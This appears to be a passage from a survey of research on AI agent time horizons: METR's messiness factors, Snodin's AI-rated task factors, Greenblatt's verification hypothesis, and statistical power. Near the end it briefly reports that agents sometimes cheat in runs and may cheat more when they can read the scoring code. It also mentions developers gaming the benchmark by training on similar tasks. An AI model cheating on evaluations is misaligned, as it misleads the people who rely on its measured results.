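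Liu and colleagues then used this line to predict human times on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, from AI results alone. They compared the predictions with the fastest human team's time on each challenge. The R² was 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. They left out the challenges that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable. Those challenges may include the hardest ones for AI relative to people, so the true scatter could be larger.

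BRIDGE is meant to replace human timing, so it treats the scatter around the line as prediction error. Researchers who want to explain the scatter can't use its predicted times, because these assume that a task's difficulty for AI can be used to predict how long it takes people. They should also predict difficulty from human time. BRIDGE does the reverse, which makes the residuals correlate with human time (at about 0.44 when R² is 0.81), so long tasks tend to look easier for AI than they should.

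### The size of the unexplained difference

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates this scatter by fitting the two-parameter model and the line together and treating the residuals as random draws from a normal distribution. One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times as long. A two-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length would be about as hard for AI as a typical nine-hour task.

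The reanalysis treats the recorded human times as exact, so this spread includes timing errors. Barry's estimates of those errors suggest that, on a logarithmic scale, they account for roughly 13% of the variance for a task with two successful baselines, 25% for a task with one, and 46% for a task whose time METR estimated. Without these errors, the factor of 4.7 would fall to about 4.2 for tasks with two baselines and 3.1 for tasks with estimated times.

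This calculation assumes that the total spread is the same for all these tasks, which may be wrong. It also covers only random errors, not errors shared by everyone METR timed, such as those caused by unfamiliarity with a particular tool. Still, it suggests that random timing errors explain less than half of the difference, and other task properties might explain much of the rest. IRT models that include task features are meant to predict this remainder.

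The spread also means that an agent's predicted success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length can be quite different from its predicted average over all tasks of that length. In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on a typical 21-minute task, but its average success rate falls to 80% at 0.8 minutes because some short tasks are unusually hard.

The reanalysis originally described METR's curve as a prediction for typical tasks. METR staff replied that it is closer to the average, because METR fits it to every task at each length, and the author agreed. The excess success rate therefore compares a task with the average for its length. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes METR's curve shallower than the curve for tasks of typical difficulty, which can exaggerate the gap between a task's equivalent length and its actual length. For example, 77%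 success on the four-hour task would make it equivalent to a 15-minute task if the slope were 0.6, but to a 30-minute task if the slope were 1.2.

### How the choice of curve changes the result

Any measure based on a predicted success rate depends on the shape of the curve used to predict it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. The success rate then halves each time the task length t increases by one horizon h, so P = 2^(−t/h). For an agent with a one-hour horizon, this predicts 6% success on a four-hour task, compared with 23% from the logistic curve. The same observed rate of 50% would exceed the prediction by 44 percentage points instead of 27.

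Ord's curve fits some models better than the logistic curve does, and others worse. Ord notes that if some tasks are easier than others per minute of work, average success will fall more slowly than this formula predicts. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares AI and people on mathematical programming problems, notes that the logistic curve's flexibility requires an additional parameter for each model.

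Barry's note for METR tests 11 alternatives to the standard fit, including curves with a maximum success rate below 100% and simple moving averages. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Much of this comes from occasional failures on very short tasks. A steep logistic curve gives these failures a very low probability, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower. Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

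These horizons imply different predictions for individual tasks. On a one-hour task, the original curve predicts about 81% success and the altered one about 88%. On a 24-hour task, they predict about 40% and 29%. If the actual success rate on the one-hour task were 85%, the task would count as easier than expected under the original curve and harder than expected under the altered one.

To compare the methods, Barry removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted results on the removed family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. The standard version, with a separate slope for each agent, did slightly worse but about as well as most of the other curves. This suggests that the differences in slope between agents are partly noise, and that a shared slope would give more reliable excess rates.

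Changing the curve shifts an agent's predictions for all tasks of the same length by the same amount. This can't change which of two four-hour tasks has the higher excess, so the choice of curve has little effect on comparisons between tasks of equal length. The choice matters more for a property found mostly in very short or very long tasks, where an error in the curve can look like an effect of the property.

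A small number of tasks can also change the fit. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when Barry used only the tasks that METR keeps private. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. On one eight-hour task, training a small language model to be a chatbot, the success rate was 0% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6. The predicted rates were very roughly 40% and 55%, so the excess went from about −40 points to about +45. Averaging the two would make the task look almost exactly as hard as its length implies, which was not true for either model.

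## Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues at METR made the first systematic attempt to explain why some tasks are harder for AI than their length implies. They listed 16 complications that are common in real work but rare in benchmarks, such as limited resources, unclear scoring and an environment that changes by itself. They scored the messiness of each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many of the 16 it had. Messier tasks tended to have a lower excess success rate (the observed rate minus the rate that length predicts).

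### What METR saw in failed runs

METR sorted 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to cause, to follow up on an impression from reading transcripts.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
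| Other | 1 | 1 |

In half of its failures, o1 abandoned the task, meaning it submitted a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution, often before looking at all the code or information it needed. Kwa and colleagues warn that the two columns cover different tasks, since o1 solved many of the easier ones and its failures come from the remaining tasks.

Contractors also read every run on five groups of task families, mostly ones where newer models had improved a lot. They looked for remaining weaknesses and for reasons the models had improved.

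Agents still had difficulty judging their own solutions when they had no tests or checking script to run. This was a problem in "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", the two hidden-function tasks mentioned earlier, because agents had to use probes sparingly. On an ordinary programming task, an agent can run its code as often as it likes and fix whatever breaks, but in these two it has to decide in advance which probes will be informative, and it gets little warning if it guesses wrong.

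Agents also tended to act before looking for information. In one task, the instructions pointed to a local file documenting an API, but agents usually guessed the endpoints and opened the file only after getting an error. In a security challenge, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding, and even the best models tried one encoding after another. METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's type and encoding.

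The hidden-function tasks were unusually hard for their length. Even agents that eventually succeeded with the programming interface began by guessing, but people may also guess first.

### The 16 factors

Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected both to make real work systematically harder than METR's tasks and to affect how well agents perform.

The table below sorts the factors into five groups for convenience. The last column applies the factors to a hidden-function task with a limited number of probes. These ratings are illustrative, not METR's.

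| Group | Factor | When a task gets the point | Hidden-function task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and scoring | No verification provided | The agent has no easy way to check its answer before submitting | 1 |
| | Not purely automatic scoring | A person judges part of the result, or the scoring program leaves some rules unchecked | 0 |
| | Non-explicit scoring | Missing details about the scoring make the best course of action uncertain | 0 |
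| | Implicit requirements | A solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | 0 |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect | 0 |
| Limited resources and mistakes | Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | 1 |
| | Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state | 1 |
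| | Irreversible mistakes | A less able but qualified person could easily make an early mistake that permanently lowers the possible score | 1 |
| Changing or adversarial environments | Dynamic environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing | 0 |
| | Exploited weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of suboptimal behavior | 0 |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent works with others in real time or manages several live processes at once | 0 |
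| Novelty and information | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | 1 |
| | Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it could not know in advance | 1 |
| | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or represents one, without deliberate simplification | 0 |
| Self-modification | Self-modification | The agent has to change itself or build itself a new tool | 0 |
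| | Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

METR's definitions are often narrower than the names suggest. For example, a task counts as having a limited resource if it limits something beyond the usual time, tokens and cost, such as the number of guesses. It counts as having irreversible mistakes if a person at the 20th percentile of ability, among people with the right background, would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of their time on the task.

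METR illustrates difficult counterfactuals with an agent trying to speed up a distributed computing system. The system occasionally slows down and fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. If it fails just after the agent changes something, the agent can't easily tell whether the change, a heavier load or chance caused the failure.

The example for implicit requirements is a task to train a good small model to a stated accuracy target. A model that took a minute to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) could hit the target and still be useless. The task gets the messiness point only if a program or a reviewer checks for solutions like this.

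Several factors overlap in the hidden-function task. It gets points for a limited resource, difficulty of resetting, irreversible mistakes and a novel constraint, all because probes run out. The score also depends heavily on the rater. A stricter rater might decide that wasting a probe is not an irreversible mistake and that a limit on probes is not a novel constraint, and would give the task 4 points instead of 6.

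A more ordinary HCAST task would score far lower. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from example files. It might get a point for resembling real work, but the agent can check the script against the examples and start again at any time.

Two internal contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. Kwa and colleagues do not report how well the three agreed, or whether several people rated the same task. They do not mention whether the raters knew how agents had performed, although they say that the people who wrote the SWAA tasks had not seen any model's results.

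Raters may disagree about messiness when its definition depends on judgments such as what a 20th-percentile person would do. In METR's experiment with its own repository, different maintainers' grades of the same solutions had correlations of 88% to 91%, but contractors' grades had correlations of only 50% to 60%. Random disagreement would make the measured effect of messiness too small. If raters knew which tasks agents had failed and let that influence their ratings, the measured effect would be too large.

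### The relation between messiness and success

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

They then fitted a straight line to the excess success rates of the HCAST tasks. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to what task length predicts. If the hidden-function task scores 6 and the data-conversion task scores 1, the line predicts a success rate about 40 points lower on the hidden-function task, even if people take equally long over both. A stricter rater might take two points off the hidden-function task's messiness score, which would raise its predicted success rate by about 16 points.

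For an agent with the typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, making a task at the agent's time horizon about 1.5 times as long would also lower the success rate by 8.1 points.

Kwa and colleagues give no confidence interval for the slope. The HCAST tasks belong to only 46 families, so it is safer to treat them as 46 observations than as 97. A rough calculation on that basis gives a 95% interval of 4 to 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced the relationship. The interval does not account for errors in the ratings or for how METR chose the factors.

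The R² of the line was 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success that remains after METR has taken task length into account. In METR's full suite, length accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success. If messiness explained a quarter of the remaining 17%, it would raise the total to only about 87%. This is a rough comparison, because the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

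Messiness is more useful for comparing tasks of similar length, which human time does little to distinguish. An R² of 0.251 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5 between messiness and excess. If both were normally distributed, the messier of two randomly chosen tasks would have the lower excess about two times in three.

Part of the remaining three quarters of the variation comes from luck and from errors in the recorded human times. No description of the task could predict these, so not all of the remainder is evidence of missing task properties. If this noise made up a third of the variation in excess success rate, for instance, messiness would account for about 38% of the part that could be predicted.

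### Success over time on messier tasks

METR scored messiness mainly to find out whether AI is improving more slowly on messy tasks or only doing worse on them by a constant amount, since slower progress would affect forecasts far more.

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks by length and messiness and tracked success rates from 2023 onwards. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy group. The messier group had lower success rates throughout, but the researchers found no sign that progress there had plateaued or was much slower.

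If the penalty for messiness stays constant, progress on messier tasks is only delayed. Assuming that each point of messiness multiplies a task's effective length by the same amount, five more points would have about the same effect as making the task 6.6 times as long, which is 2.7 doublings. With the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, agents would reach a given success rate on the messier tasks about a year and a half later.

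The comparison of trends could miss moderate differences. Equal gains in percentage points can reflect different gains in ability, because going from 10% to 50% takes a larger improvement in log-odds (2.2) than going from 40% to 80% (1.8). The messier group also contains tasks that are only moderately messy. The average score is 3.2 and few short tasks score high, so a task of under an hour could be in this group and still have far fewer complications than a research project.

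In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR says it designed its checks on more realistic tasks to detect large differences in trend. It does not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the tasks AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Because METR considers these tasks closer to real work, Witkin argues that it should have emphasized this result rather than its published time horizons, which average over clean and messy tasks.

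The current success rate, not just the trend, matters to anyone deciding whether to give an agent real work today. But the 30% figure overstates the effect of messiness. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so agents would do worse on the messier half of the suite even if messiness had no effect. The 8.1-point slope is a fairer measure of the penalty because it reflects an attempt to account for length. The 30% figure also describes models from early 2025 and before, and success rates on both groups of tasks were rising quickly.

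### Problems with the measure

METR tested the factors on the same tasks that had suggested them. Its staff had watched agents struggle with hidden functions and with probes that used up resources, and then included limited resources, missing verification and information seeking in the list of factors. The hidden-function tasks get a point for each of these, and their low success rates contribute to the negative slope. Some relation between the factors and success rates would be likely even if the factors didn't matter in general, because people who look through failures usually find something the failed tasks have in common.

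Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing the factors as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They selected only factors that seemed relevant to the models' performance and that they expected to make tasks harder. They therefore expect the measured relation between messiness and performance to be stronger than it should be, and adjustments for messiness to work less well for models from long before or after the study. A fairer test would fix the list of factors first, then apply it to tasks whose results weren't used to choose them.

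The list also leaves out complications that might help AI relative to people, such as the unfamiliar tools that slowed METR's contractors. In a small METR experiment with scrambled file names, o1 did better on the messier version of a task.

Messier tasks tend to be longer, and this correlation causes errors in both directions. METR first predicts success from length alone and then compares what is left with messiness. The first step therefore attributes some of the effect of messiness to length, which makes the slope in the second step too small. In a simple linear model fitted to the same tasks at both steps, the slope is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of length. If r were 0.5, the true penalty would be 10.8 points instead of 8.1.

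Errors in human times, by contrast, probably lead METR to overstate the effect of messiness. METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes the recorded times for some tasks too short, and messy tasks are likely to be among them. Some of the shortfall that METR attributes to messiness would then be due to task length.

Memorized solutions could also exaggerate the effect of messiness. Witkin notes that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the time-horizon study, and 11 of these consist of tasks with public solutions. Neat, self-contained puzzles seem more likely than messy tasks to have published answers. If so, agents may do better on them partly because they have seen the answers.

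The score gives every factor the same weight, so it can't show which ones matter. Suppose missing verification reduced success by 30 points and the other 15 factors had no effect. Tasks without verification would tend to have higher totals, so success would still fall as the score rose. Someone using the score would expect an agent to struggle with a dynamic environment or real-time coordination, although neither made any difference.

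Estimates of 16 separate effects from 46 task families would have been very imprecise, especially because several factors tend to occur together. METR (2026) says more generally that the time-horizon data are insufficient for some secondary analyses. The next section covers later tests of single factors on newer models.

Some of the factors hardly occur in METR's tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, a program scores every task, and no task involves other autonomous agents, although a few require code that can withstand an adversary. Few tasks punish a single mistake or have a scarce resource, and most environments change only when the agent acts. METR sees these as the main differences between its suite and real work, so it has the least evidence about the factors that would matter most for applying the results elsewhere.

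The narrow range of scores also means the slope can't predict how agents would do on much messier tasks, such as those with twice as many complications as any in the suite. A research paper that scored 15 would be almost 12 points above the average task, so the line would put its success rate about 96 percentage points lower, which would be below zero for nearly any task. Kwa and colleagues use the straight line only as a rough summary.

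The models are also old now. The first version of the study went up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later version adds o3 and o4-mini but reports an identical slope and R², so METR probably did not recalculate the regression. Agents' weaknesses can change a lot between generations, as the fall in repeated failed actions between GPT-4 and o1 suggests. A factor that seriously hindered agents in early 2025 may be minor for current ones, while others may matter more now that agents attempt longer and more open-ended work.

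METR added 73 tasks to its suite in January 2026 and used the new version to measure 14 models, but did not publish messiness scores with the results. The new tasks would be a better test of the 16 factors than the original ones if the raters did not know how agents had performed on them. Such a test is still needed because METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions lists messiness as one way in which tasks of the same length differ. According to the note, the mix of tasks at each length often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

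## Testing whether feedback, novelty and familiarity explain the difference

A messiness score can't show which properties matter, so researchers have also proposed more specific reasons why an agent does better at one two-hour task than at another. The agent may be able to check its work easily, the solution may use known methods, the task may resemble the model's training tasks, or the work may divide into short parts. In 2026, Ben Snodin used an AI model to rate METR's tasks on these factors and found almost no relation between the individual factors and the excess success rate. The test was too small to detect moderate effects, so its result is compatible with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks than task length predicts.

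### Why each property might help AI more than people

All of these properties help people too. A person with good tests finishes sooner, which shortens the recorded human time and raises the success rate that the curve predicts for AI. A property therefore explains the difference only if it helps AI more than it helps people.

Easy checking could help AI in two ways. During a task, unlimited testing makes up for an agent's poor judgment of its own solutions. In training, developers have a model attempt many tasks, use checks to score the attempts, and reinforce those that score well. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that some answers take as long to check as to find, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) summarizes Wei's rule as saying that the ease of training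 AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying the results.

Tasks that known approaches can solve favor AI because a model is trained on far more text than any one person has read. It can reproduce a published technique that a person would have to look up or work out again. If no published technique is enough to solve the task, the model loses this advantage.

Familiarity is the amount of practice a model or person has had on similar tasks. A task can use well-known methods and still look unlike anything in a model's training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST's public documentation describes each task, so a developer could generate similar tasks, or pay a data company to write them, and train a model on them. METR's baseliners had no such practice. Most of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, and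 OpenAI has said that it targets these skills. METR's original plot used only 14 tasks in that range, so practice on a few types of task could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

Short parts help an agent only if it can tell when one has gone wrong. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon, and a two-hour task divides into 20 six-minute parts. With the typical slope, the agent should complete a six-minute task 93% of the time. If all 20 parts had to succeed at the first attempt and failures were independent, it would complete the whole task only 24% of the time, below the 50% that the curve predicts. If it could notice each failure and retry that part once, with the same chance of success, it would complete the task 91% of the time. That figure is optimistic, because an agent that fails at something once will often fail at it again.

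Toby Ord's half-life model also treats a task as a long series of chances to fail. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

### Greenblatt's hypothesis

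In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI agents are unusually good at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require many novel ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet.

Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but later estimated that they were about 20 times as long, with well over 100 times also plausible. For models available in March 2026, that meant a 50% horizon between a month and several years, if the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. With the typical slope, a 20-fold gap means an agent would complete 93% of these tasks at a length where it completes half of METR's.

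In the proposed mechanism, the agent writes tests and then keeps improving its solution against them. A bad decision does little lasting damage, because the agent can see from the tests that it failed and try something else. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that the agent can check for itself, tasks that only the developer can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The gap in performance seems much larger between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, whether the agent can check its work during the task matters more than whether a training score is available.

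The need for novel ideas limits this loop because an agent can't reach them through many small improvements. Greenblatt gives distributed systems and algorithm-heavy programs as examples of software that is harder to build step by step.

Greenblatt also tested this idea on a few tasks. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work on two software projects that would take people an estimated 3 to 30 years. On an AI research task that required improving something already well optimized, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, and they mainly struggled to find good ideas and choose between them. The contrast fits the hypothesis, but the sample is small, the human times are estimates, and the agents had guidance that took one to two hours to write. METR has similarly suggested that agents did well on the MirrorCode benchmark because its tasks are precisely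 specified and resemble tasks they were trained on.

### Snodin's test

Snodin examined the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks but not SWAA. For each task, Snodin put GPT-5.4 inside the task environment with the tools and files an agent attempting the task would have. The model explored the files, looked for scoring code and rated the task on 20 yes-or-no factors, giving an explanation and a confidence level for each. It also rated three things on scales, including the creativity required and how much harder the task is for AI than for people. Six further factors combine the yes-or-no ratings.

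The table lists the factors closest to the four hypotheses, with the most similar item on METR's messiness list.

| Hypothesis | Snodin's factor | When a task has it | Opposite on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Cheap check of exact score | The agent can check its exact score cheaply and without limit | No verification provided |
| | Cheap check of a proxy | The agent can check a good numerical substitute, such as the share of tests passed | No verification provided |
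| | Cheap reset | The agent can recover easily from any state it reaches | Hard to reset |
| Known approaches | Only known approaches | The agent can combine approaches whose steps it roughly knows | Novel situation |
| | No novel ideation | Every necessary idea is on the internet or in the task's files | Novel situation |
| Familiarity | Close to training distribution | The task is probably of a kind that developers train models on | None |
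| Short parts | Short tasks in a trenchcoat | Each part takes an expert less than 5% of the total time | None |
| | Parallelizable | A team of experts could finish in less than 10% of one expert's time | None |

Snodin developed the factors, the prompt and the metrics on a small subset of the tasks. Before running the full analysis, Snodin pre-registered three factors as the most promising, so that the choice couldn't depend on its results. One of them, ENI, is Greenblatt's hypothesis without the requirement that the task be software engineering. A task has ENI if the agent can easily check a good proxy for its score and needs no novel ideas. Another, SSKB, covers tasks that an agent can solve by gradually improving a solution with known approaches, and tasks too routine to need gradual improvement. The hidden-function tasks would probably have neither, because the limit on probes also limits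 checking.

Snodin then averaged the excess success rate over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6), and compared each factor with it in three ways:

- the correlation between the factor and the excess
- the difference in average excess between tasks with and without the factor
- how well the factor predicts whether a task is easier or harder than expected, ignoring tasks with an excess near zero.

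The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of the tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric each time. Snodin expected each factor to make tasks easier for AI, so a factor counted as significant only if its whole interval was above zero.

Testing many factors makes false positives likely. If 25 factors had no effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, one or two would look significant on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 25 factors must be significant at the 0.2% level. This correction is stricter than necessary here because several factors overlap or are built from one another.

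The result was almost entirely null. The three favored factors had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Among the other factors, "only known approaches" was barely significant on one of the three metrics, and nothing else was significant in the expected direction. Even without the correction, few factors were significant.

That single positive result is weak evidence. The correction accounts for testing several factors but not for testing on three metrics, so the chance of a false positive on at least one metric could be as high as 15%. The definition is also close to asking whether an AI agent can do the task, since GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent could solve it by combining approaches it already knew. If GPT-5.4 can roughly estimate what similar models can do, its answer could predict their success even if the novelty of the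 approach made no difference.

### Snodin's explanations

Snodin still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of tasks than at others, including within METR's suite. The null result moved Snodin only moderately toward thinking that simple, objectively measurable properties can't easily describe the difference. Snodin's best guess is that agents do well on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step, and that both patterns are connected to their difficulty in coming up with new approaches.

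The difference may be larger outside METR's suite, which would help explain the null result. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and it excludes work that people could trivially split into independent pieces. This leaves few vague tasks to compare with clear ones, and probably few that consist only of short parts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on ordinary computer programs, gives this explanation some support. In it, 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents, apparently because of the perception and interaction they required.

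Problems with the outcome measure could also hide a real effect. Human times are imprecise, and some tasks depend on websites that have changed since people attempted them. A run in which the agent cheats scores zero, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. If agents cheat more often when they have access to the scoring code, those tasks would have lower success rates, which could hide the effect that the checking hypothesis predicts.

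Snodin also suggests that the factors were too vague or too simple, or that the most important ones were missing. A yes-or-no rating treats a task that needs one small new idea the same as one that needs a breakthrough. Several factors may also matter at once and be correlated in complicated ways.

### AI models as raters

An AI model can rate hundreds of tasks using the same instructions and explore each environment in a way that would take a person hours. In limited spot checks, Snodin found the ratings reasonable. But some definitions were vague, and Snodin didn't always know a task well enough to judge whether GPT-5.4 was right. Without a comparison with human ratings, it is hard to say how much error the ratings contain.

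*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI ratings do contain useful information about difficulty. The researchers used such ratings to predict which coding tasks agents would complete. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate properties such as how hard a solution is to verify and how unusual the task is, mostly on five-point scales, and had GPT-5.4 explore the code and rate its structure. These ratings predicted success better than each agent's average success rate did. However, the study did not compare AI with people, so the ratings may have predicted success partly by identifying tasks that take everyone a long time.

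Ge and colleagues' results also bear on Snodin's suggestion that GPT-5.4 might have rated the tasks better with access to reference solutions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictions rank a random success above a random failure. On GSO, whose tasks involve making programs faster, adding the reference solution raised the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. On three other benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.012. A reference solution may help a rater most when the problem statement gives little idea of how much ingenuity the solution requires.

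The choice of rater mattered on GSO. With most of the ratings from GPT-5.4, the AUC was 0.701, compared with 0.804 for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified their AUCs differed by only 0.007, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 did slightly better. Another model's ratings might therefore have revealed more about METR's tasks, but these results give no reason to consider GPT-5.4 a poor rater in general.

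### What a test of this size can detect

Whether a correlation is significant depends on the number of independent tasks, n. It must be at least

r = t/√(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution for the chosen significance level. With 100 independent tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant alone in a two-sided test at the 5% level. After a one-sided correction for 25 tests, it has to reach about 0.29.

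Snodin does not state the number of tasks. METR's suite had 228 tasks at the time, and if it still included all 66 SWAA tasks, removing them would leave 162. Tasks in the same family tend to share both their ratings and their results, so the effective number of independent observations is probably between 80, the approximate number of families in the whole suite according to METR's March 2026 note, and 162. Snodin doesn't mention keeping families together in the bootstrap. If it resampled tasks individually, the intervals are too narrow.

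| Independent tasks | Significant alone | Significant after correction | True correlation with an 80% chance of passing the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 162 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The last column matters most for interpreting a null result. A factor whose true correlation is exactly at the threshold will fail about half the time, because its measured value will fall below the threshold by chance.

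These correlations correspond to fairly large effects. According to the LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data, tasks of the same length vary in their difficulty for AI by a factor of about 4.7 per standard deviation. With 100 independent tasks, a property that half of them share must therefore change their effective length by a factor of about 2.4 to reach the corrected threshold. The required factor rises to 4.4 if one task in ten has the property, and to 13 if three in a hundred do. This test would usually miss a doubling of effective length, which would matter a great deal to someone deciding what to delegate.

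Errors in the ratings and in the excess success rate make an effect even harder to detect. Suppose a factor's true correlation with the difference in difficulty is 0.40. If errors account for 40% of the variance in the ratings and a third of the variance in the excess success rate, the measured correlation falls to 0.40 × √(0.60 × 0.67), or about 0.25. With 100 tasks, this fairly strong effect would then fail the corrected test.

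The four models are also so strong that ceiling effects hide some of the variation among short tasks. For example, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts about 81% success on a one-hour task, so even a 100% success rate would exceed the prediction by only 19 percentage points. Older models would show more of this variation, although they might not have the same strengths.

Snodin's result is better evidence against very large effects. If one task in ten had the properties that Greenblatt describes and they made a 20-fold difference within METR's suite, the correlation with difficulty would be nearly 0.6. A test with 100 independent tasks should detect that, even with substantial errors in the ratings. But the 20-fold figure compares METR's suite with much larger projects outside it, where an agent can test and fix its work thousands of times. On a two-hour task, the same properties may give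 a much smaller advantage.

### Why the messiness result can also hold

METR found a correlation of about −0.5 between messiness and the excess success rate, which is far larger than any effect Snodin found. Much of this gap could come from comparing a sum with its parts. If 16 independent factors vary equally and have equal effects, and their sum has a correlation of 0.5 with the excess, then each factor alone has a correlation of

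0.5/√16 = 0.125

Detecting a correlation of 0.125 with 80% probability, after correcting for 25 tests, would take about 880 independent tasks. If the factors tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, a single factor's correlation rises to about 0.20, which is still below the corrected threshold for 162 tasks. Summing the factors also cancels some rating errors, because a rater who wrongly gives a task one point may wrongly withhold another.

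Snodin's combined factors don't have this advantage. ENI requires two conditions, so a task that fails one gets the same zero as a task that fails both. A messiness score would give the two tasks different totals.

The raters also differed. METR's staff and contractors may have understood the tasks better than GPT-5.4 did, especially tasks whose difficulty only becomes clear during an attempt. But they may have known which tasks agents had failed, while GPT-5.4's instructions did not include the results.

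METR's regression also used older models, released up to early 2025, while Snodin's four models are from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer agents may be better at looking for information or testing their own work, which would have shrunk some of the old penalties.

The two studies also chose their factors differently. Kwa and colleagues at METR chose theirs after watching agents fail on the same tasks, which probably inflated their result. Snodin worked mainly from current theories about where agents are strong and named the most promising factors in advance. Snodin's list has no equivalent for several of METR's factors, such as an environment that changes by itself or a need for real-time coordination, so some of the relation METR found could come from factors that Snodin didn't test.

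The arithmetic of sums can reconcile the two results without the other differences. This does not show that METR's slope is accurate, because a slope inflated by the choice of factors would be equally compatible with Snodin's null result.

### A reanalysis that could separate the explanations

The most informative reanalysis would apply both sets of ratings to both groups of models, on the tasks the two studies share. It would add up Snodin's factors as METR did, with the expected direction of each fixed beforehand, and test METR's 16 factors one at a time as Snodin did. GPT-5.4 would also rate METR's 16 factors, so that human and AI ratings of the same properties could be compared.

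| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Many small effects add up | The sum of Snodin's factors predicts the excess for the four recent models, although the single factors do not |
| GPT-5.4 rates less accurately than people | For the same models and the same 16 factors, human ratings predict the excess and GPT-5.4's do not |
| Agents have changed | The original human ratings predict the excess for older models but not for recent ones |
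| METR's choice of factors inflated its result | For the same older models, messiness predicts the excess on the original tasks but much less well on new ones |

The last comparison is possible because METR ran several older models, including two versions of GPT-4, on its enlarged suite. Raters who had not seen the results could score the 73 added tasks for messiness. Because the models would be the same, a weaker relation with messiness on the new tasks would suggest that the way METR chose its factors explains the change, rather than progress in AI.

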